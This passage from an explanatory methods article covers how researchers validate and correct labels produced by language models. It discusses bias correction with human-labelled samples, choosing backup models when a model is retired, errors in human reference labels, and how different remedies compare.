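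Eddie Yang and colleagues, who used 15 models to relabel the data from 14 political science papers, also studied the correction. It reduced bias, but Yang (2025) reports that it often increased standard errors and needed a human-labelled sample of 600 to 1,000 or more to be worthwhile. Card rightly objects to comparing those standard errors with the uncorrected ones. In the worked example, the uncorrected estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points but is 8 points too high.

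### Replacing a retired model

A company can withdraw a model before other researchers have checked its labels. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, developed a workflow called SILICON to deal with this problem and tested it on nine text classification tasks from management research. The workflow first tries to reduce errors from four sources, so that these errors are not later mistaken for differences between models.

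| Source of error | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Written once, or refined over several rounds | Refined guidelines raised the model's kappa with human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Human reference labels | Research assistants who had helped refine the guidelines, or others who had not | Kappa among the first group was 0.1 to 0.4 higher |
| Prompt | Guidelines in the system prompt, or in the user's message | No significant difference |
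| Model | Seven models | No model was best on every task |

The result for guidelines is partly due to the study's design. The human labellers used the refined version, so a model given different guidelines was bound to match their labels less often.

To prepare for a model's retirement, the researcher uses the original model and several open-weight (downloadable) models to label the same human-labelled items. A logistic regression then tests whether each open model matches the human labels less often than the original does. An open model can serve as a backup if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Every task whose best model was closed had at least one such backup.

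Passing this test is only limited evidence that two models perform alike, because a large difference can go undetected in a small sample. If two models label 200 items and exactly one of them is right on a quarter of those items, a gap of nearly 7 percentage points would still pass. When models sorted customer service messages by intent, the best closed model had a kappa of 0.43 with the human labels and no open model exceeded 0.25, yet at least one open model passed. The test uses the share of exact matches instead of kappa, which may explain part of this. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall within it.

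A backup model with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes and change a study's conclusions. Yang and Wang found that leading models with similar scores on a reasoning test gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions. Researchers should therefore rerun the final analysis with the backup model as well as compare its accuracy. They can also use a random human-labelled sample to correct the backup model's labels without collecting more human labels.

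### When the human label may be wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. This is reasonable for a question such as whether a manifesto mentions immigration. But nobody can directly observe whether a task *could* be automated, so the people labelling it may be guessing too.

In the worked example, 32% is an estimate of the share of all 10,000 tasks that these particular people would have called exposed. Suppose they recognize every exposed task but also wrongly call 10% of the unexposed ones exposed. The true share would then be about 24%, outside the corrected 95% interval. If a second group of people labelled the same 200 tasks and called 36% of them exposed, the corrected share would be 38%. The standard error of 2.8 points doesn't include the uncertainty from labellers' mistakes or from the choice of labellers, which could be large, since the expert reviewers of Civil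 Service tasks agreed poorly with one another.

Human errors also make it harder to choose a model. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for this, which for two labels becomes

agreement with people = (1 − 2e) × true accuracy + e + J

Here e is the human error rate, and J is how much more often the model and the people give the same label, right or wrong, than their accuracy alone would explain. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of tasks. A model that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors will agree with them on 82%. A model that is 80% accurate but repeats all their mistakes will agree with them on 90%, so a researcher who chose by agreement would pick the worse model.

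Cheng and colleagues estimated J by treating labels as true when all three human assistants agreed on them. The estimate was close to zero for the best model on four of six tasks. However, this method can't detect a mistake that all three assistants make.

### What each remedy can repair

The main alternatives are to report every model's result, with or without pooling the estimates, and to compare the labels with outside outcomes, such as whether firms have automated the work.

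| Problem | Random human sample | Every model's result | Outside outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model makes unusual errors | Corrects them on average | Reveals them | May reveal them |
| All models share an error that people do not make | Corrects it on average | Misses it | May reveal it |
| People and models share an error | Misses it | Misses it | May reveal it |
| A researcher picks a convenient model or prompt | Removes most of the benefit | Reveals it, if the researcher names the models and prompts in advance | Helps little |
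| The definition allows several answers | Hides it, unless several people label each task | May reveal it | Does not settle it |

Reporting every model's result would have warned readers that the county employment estimates changed sign depending on the rater. But the right answer can fall outside the range of the models' results. This may have happened when Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of reading lessons. The models' scores gave estimates of the lessons' effect from 0.19 to 0.35, while the original human scores had given 0.44. If the human scores are right, all eight models' scores led to underestimates of it. Correcting the models' scores with a random sample of human-scored essays would have addressed this.

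Of the three, only outside outcomes can expose a mistake shared by people and models, but use of a technology can lag behind what it can do. Researchers also shouldn't choose exposure labels because they predict job losses and then use those labels to show that exposure causes job losses.

Direct trials could help with both problems. The correction formula doesn't require the reference label to be a person's opinion. A researcher could draw 200 tasks at random, test whether current technology can do each one to an agreed standard, and use the results in place of the human labels. Testing 200 tasks is far more practical than testing nearly 19,000. The trials would work best for tasks done on a computer. They would measure what technology can do, but not whether typical employers would use it to cut labour, which is the Atlas's question.
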